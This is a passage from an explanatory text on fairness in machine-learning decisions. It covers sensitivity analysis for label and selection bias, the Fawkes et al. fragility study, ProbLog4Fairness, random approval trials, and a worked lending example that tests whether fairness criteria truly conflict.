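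That constraint is easy to defend, because a person's job can't change where they were born. But it came from the researchers, not the data, and a bad constraint can affect the results just as much. In an experiment with artificial data, the usual estimate was that a classifier would have accepted nearly 60% of the people it rejected in one group if they had belonged to the other. When the researchers forbade an arrow from group to one of the features, the estimate fell below 1%, with little apparent uncertainty.

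### How wrong would the data have to be?

An analyst who can't identify the right account can still use *sensitivity analysis* to find how large a bias would have to be to overturn a finding. The analyst picks a type of bias and a measure of its size, such as the share of labels that are wrong, and works out every value a fairness measure could take at each size. The finding is in doubt once the bias is large enough that at least one of those values would support the opposite conclusion.

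Suppose a tool flags 100 of 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the records, 70 of the flagged people are positive in the first group and 60 in the second, so the PPVs differ by 10 points. Ten wrong labels out of 2,000, or 0.5%, could account for the whole gap. If 2% of the labels in each group might be wrong, the first group's true PPV could be anything from 50% to 90%. Label errors would not change the share of people flagged, which is 10% in both groups.

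Fogliato and colleagues' calculation about hidden reoffenders in Broward County was a sensitivity analysis of this kind. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built software that does the same for many combinations of biases and criteria. They modelled three biases:

- *Proxy label bias*: the recorded label differs from the true outcome.
- *Selection bias*: the data cover only part of the population.
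- *Extra-classificatory policy bias*: the institution affects the outcome through something other than the classification. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default.

These problems are common in the datasets that fairness researchers use. The paper's detailed table lists 12 datasets that come with a concrete decision, such as whether to lend. In the researchers' judgement, all 12 have at least one of the biases and eight have all three.

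Fawkes and colleagues then trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets, combining three kinds of model with six fairness criteria, and calculated the largest gap between groups that each level of bias would allow. On average, demographic parity was the most robust criterion, followed by equal error rates and then predictive parity, but the order varied between datasets. Predictive parity for positive decisions tended to be more fragile when one group or one outcome was rare.

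Small biases can be enough to make a result uninformative. Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult dataset to satisfy equalized odds. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population were missing, the true gap between groups could be as large as the measure allows. This is a worst case, in which the wrong labels and missing people are concentrated where they widen the gap most, such as among the high earners in one group. The data therefore can't rule out a large gap, but this doesn't mean that one is likely.

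Further assumptions narrow the range. In a reanalysis of the COMPAS data, Fawkes and colleagues assumed that there were no false arrests and that police missed flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often within each racial group. Under these assumptions, the recorded false negative rate equals the true one, as in the earlier example of police detection, and the range shrinks to a single figure. That figure is only as reliable as the assumptions. The researchers recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible so that analysts can see which ones produce the result.

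Later work identified chance as another source of fragility. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports tests that repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets, sometimes retraining the classifier and sometimes keeping it fixed. Fairness measures varied widely from sample to sample, so an audit of a small sample may be unreliable even if every label is correct.

### Writing the assumed bias as a program

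Sometimes a designer suspects a specific bias. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, write such a suspicion as a short program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules that hold with a stated probability. One of their examples concerns loan officers who turn down some good applicants from poor neighbourhoods. In plain words, the program has three rules:

1. A neural network supplies the probability that an applicant can repay.
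2. If the applicant lives in a poor neighbourhood, there is a 10% chance of bias against them.
3. The applicant gets a loan if they can repay and there is no bias against them.

The training data contain only the officers' decisions. Suppose the network gives someone from a poor neighbourhood an 80% chance of being able to repay. The program applies the rules about bias and predicts a 72% chance that the officer approved them. Training adjusts the network until the program's predictions, rather than the network's own, match the recorded decisions. The lender can then drop the rules about bias and use the network alone.

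Other versions of the program cover misleading features. For example, a lender might judge job stability by days worked in the past three years, which understates it for women who took maternity leave. The method can also represent past discrimination that worsened people's features as well as their outcomes, but the designer must then describe a world without that discrimination, as with the FiND world.

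Adriaensen and colleagues tested ProbLog4Fairness on 856 students whose actual exam results were available. In an earlier study, annotators primed to be biased against male students had guessed who would pass. Models trained on these guesses with ProbLog4Fairness predicted the actual results better than models trained with rival methods for reducing bias. When the researchers instead judged the models against the annotators' guesses, the rival methods wrongly appeared better.

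The designer still has to find the right probabilities. In simulated data with a label bias of 30%, accuracy was highest when the assumed bias was also 30%, and small errors in that assumption did little harm. But the figure can't be reliably learned through training alone. Officers would approve 36% of applicants from poor neighbourhoods if 40% could repay and bias led officers to reject a tenth of those, but also if 45% could repay and bias led officers to reject a fifth of those. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities from a small sample of people for whom they have both the true and the recorded labels.

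### Evidence from outside the records

Victim surveys can help to separate differences in offending from differences in policing. White people make up 60% of US residents but 46% of people arrested for rape, robbery and assault. The Bureau of Justice Statistics has compared such arrest figures with a national survey in which victims describe offenders, to estimate how much of the difference reflects offending. Surveys like this are little use for drug offences, which usually have no victim to ask. They also describe groups rather than individuals, so they can help to correct a base rate but can't show which of the people COMPAS rated as low risk went on to offend.

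**Random approval** shows what would have happened to people an institution normally rejects. In the earlier lending example, the bank never lent to the 500 low-signal applicants in group B, so the group's base rate could be from 40% to 90%. Suppose it now lends to 100 of them at random and 40 repay. Allowing for the usual margin of error, about 30% to 50% of low-signal applicants would repay, which puts the group's base rate between 55% and 65%. The other 60 loans default, which hurts the borrowers as well as the bank. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants by lottery.

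Lenders have run such trials. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from one trial to test credit models on a representative sample of the whole population of borrowers. They concluded that lenders have more to gain from correcting how they evaluate their models than from correcting how they train them.

**Audits of labels** compare a sample of recorded labels with a more reliable measurement, such as the exam results used to check the annotators' guesses. Adriaensen and colleagues also used a collection of celebrity photographs for which other researchers had rechecked the label "mouth slightly open". Errors were more common for some kinds of picture than others, and training on the corrected labels improved a standard measure of performance by about 10%. An audit has to include negatives as well as positives, because one that checks only recorded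 arrests may find false arrests but can't find offences that police missed.

**Another agency's records** may cover outcomes that the institution can't see. A credit bureau can often see how people whom one bank rejected handled their debts elsewhere, though it may miss informal loans. But the bureau's label may describe a different outcome from the one the lender wants to predict. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 credit scores from the bureau TransUnion, along with whether each person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans on standard terms, 18% of people defaulted on some account, while the chance of default on an individual new loan was about 2%.

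To find out whether decisions affect outcomes, researchers need similar people who were treated differently. Duarte and Fonseca found them on either side of a deadline in a credit-scoring rule.

### Reading an impossibility result in a real case

Someone who meets a claim that fairness is impossible in a particular case can work through it in five steps:

1. Name the true outcome, and say how the recorded label might differ from it.
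2. Trace how the labels and the people entered the data, and look for outside evidence about each stage.
3. Ask whether the outcome responds to the decision or to anything else the institution controls.
4. State which differences between the groups the decision will take as given, and why.
5. Report the conclusion under every account that the evidence leaves plausible.

Suppose a bank lent to 800 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 of 1,000 from group B. Of these borrowers, 90% in group A and 80% in group B repaid. A consultant tells the bank that it can't satisfy all the fairness criteria because the base rates differ.

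The bank wants to know who would repay at its standard interest rate. Its records leave out everyone it rejected, and it charged most borrowers in group B a higher rate, which may have caused some of the defaults. It therefore runs two trials. It first lends to a random sample of the people it would normally reject, on the terms it usually gives their group, and 60% repay in each group. It then offers the standard rate to a random sample of all applicants from group B, and 76% repay. The bank can now compare four accounts:

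| Account | Repayment in A | Repayment in B | Do the criteria conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers only | 90% | 80% | Yes |
| All applicants, before the trials | 72–92% | 40–90% | Unknown |
| All applicants, at current interest rates | 84% | 70% | Yes |
| All applicants, at the standard rate | 84% | 76% | Yes |

The bank's own pricing explains 6 points of the 14-point gap between the groups. Errors in the labels could explain the other 8 only if about a third of the recorded defaults in group B were mistakes, which an audit could check. If the audit finds few mistakes, the consultant is right that the criteria conflict, even at the standard rate.

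Suppose the remaining gap comes from lower incomes in group B. If the bank takes that difference as given and keeps its loans as they are, it has to choose between the criteria. It could instead offer smaller loans or longer repayment periods, and run another trial to see whether the gap shrinks.
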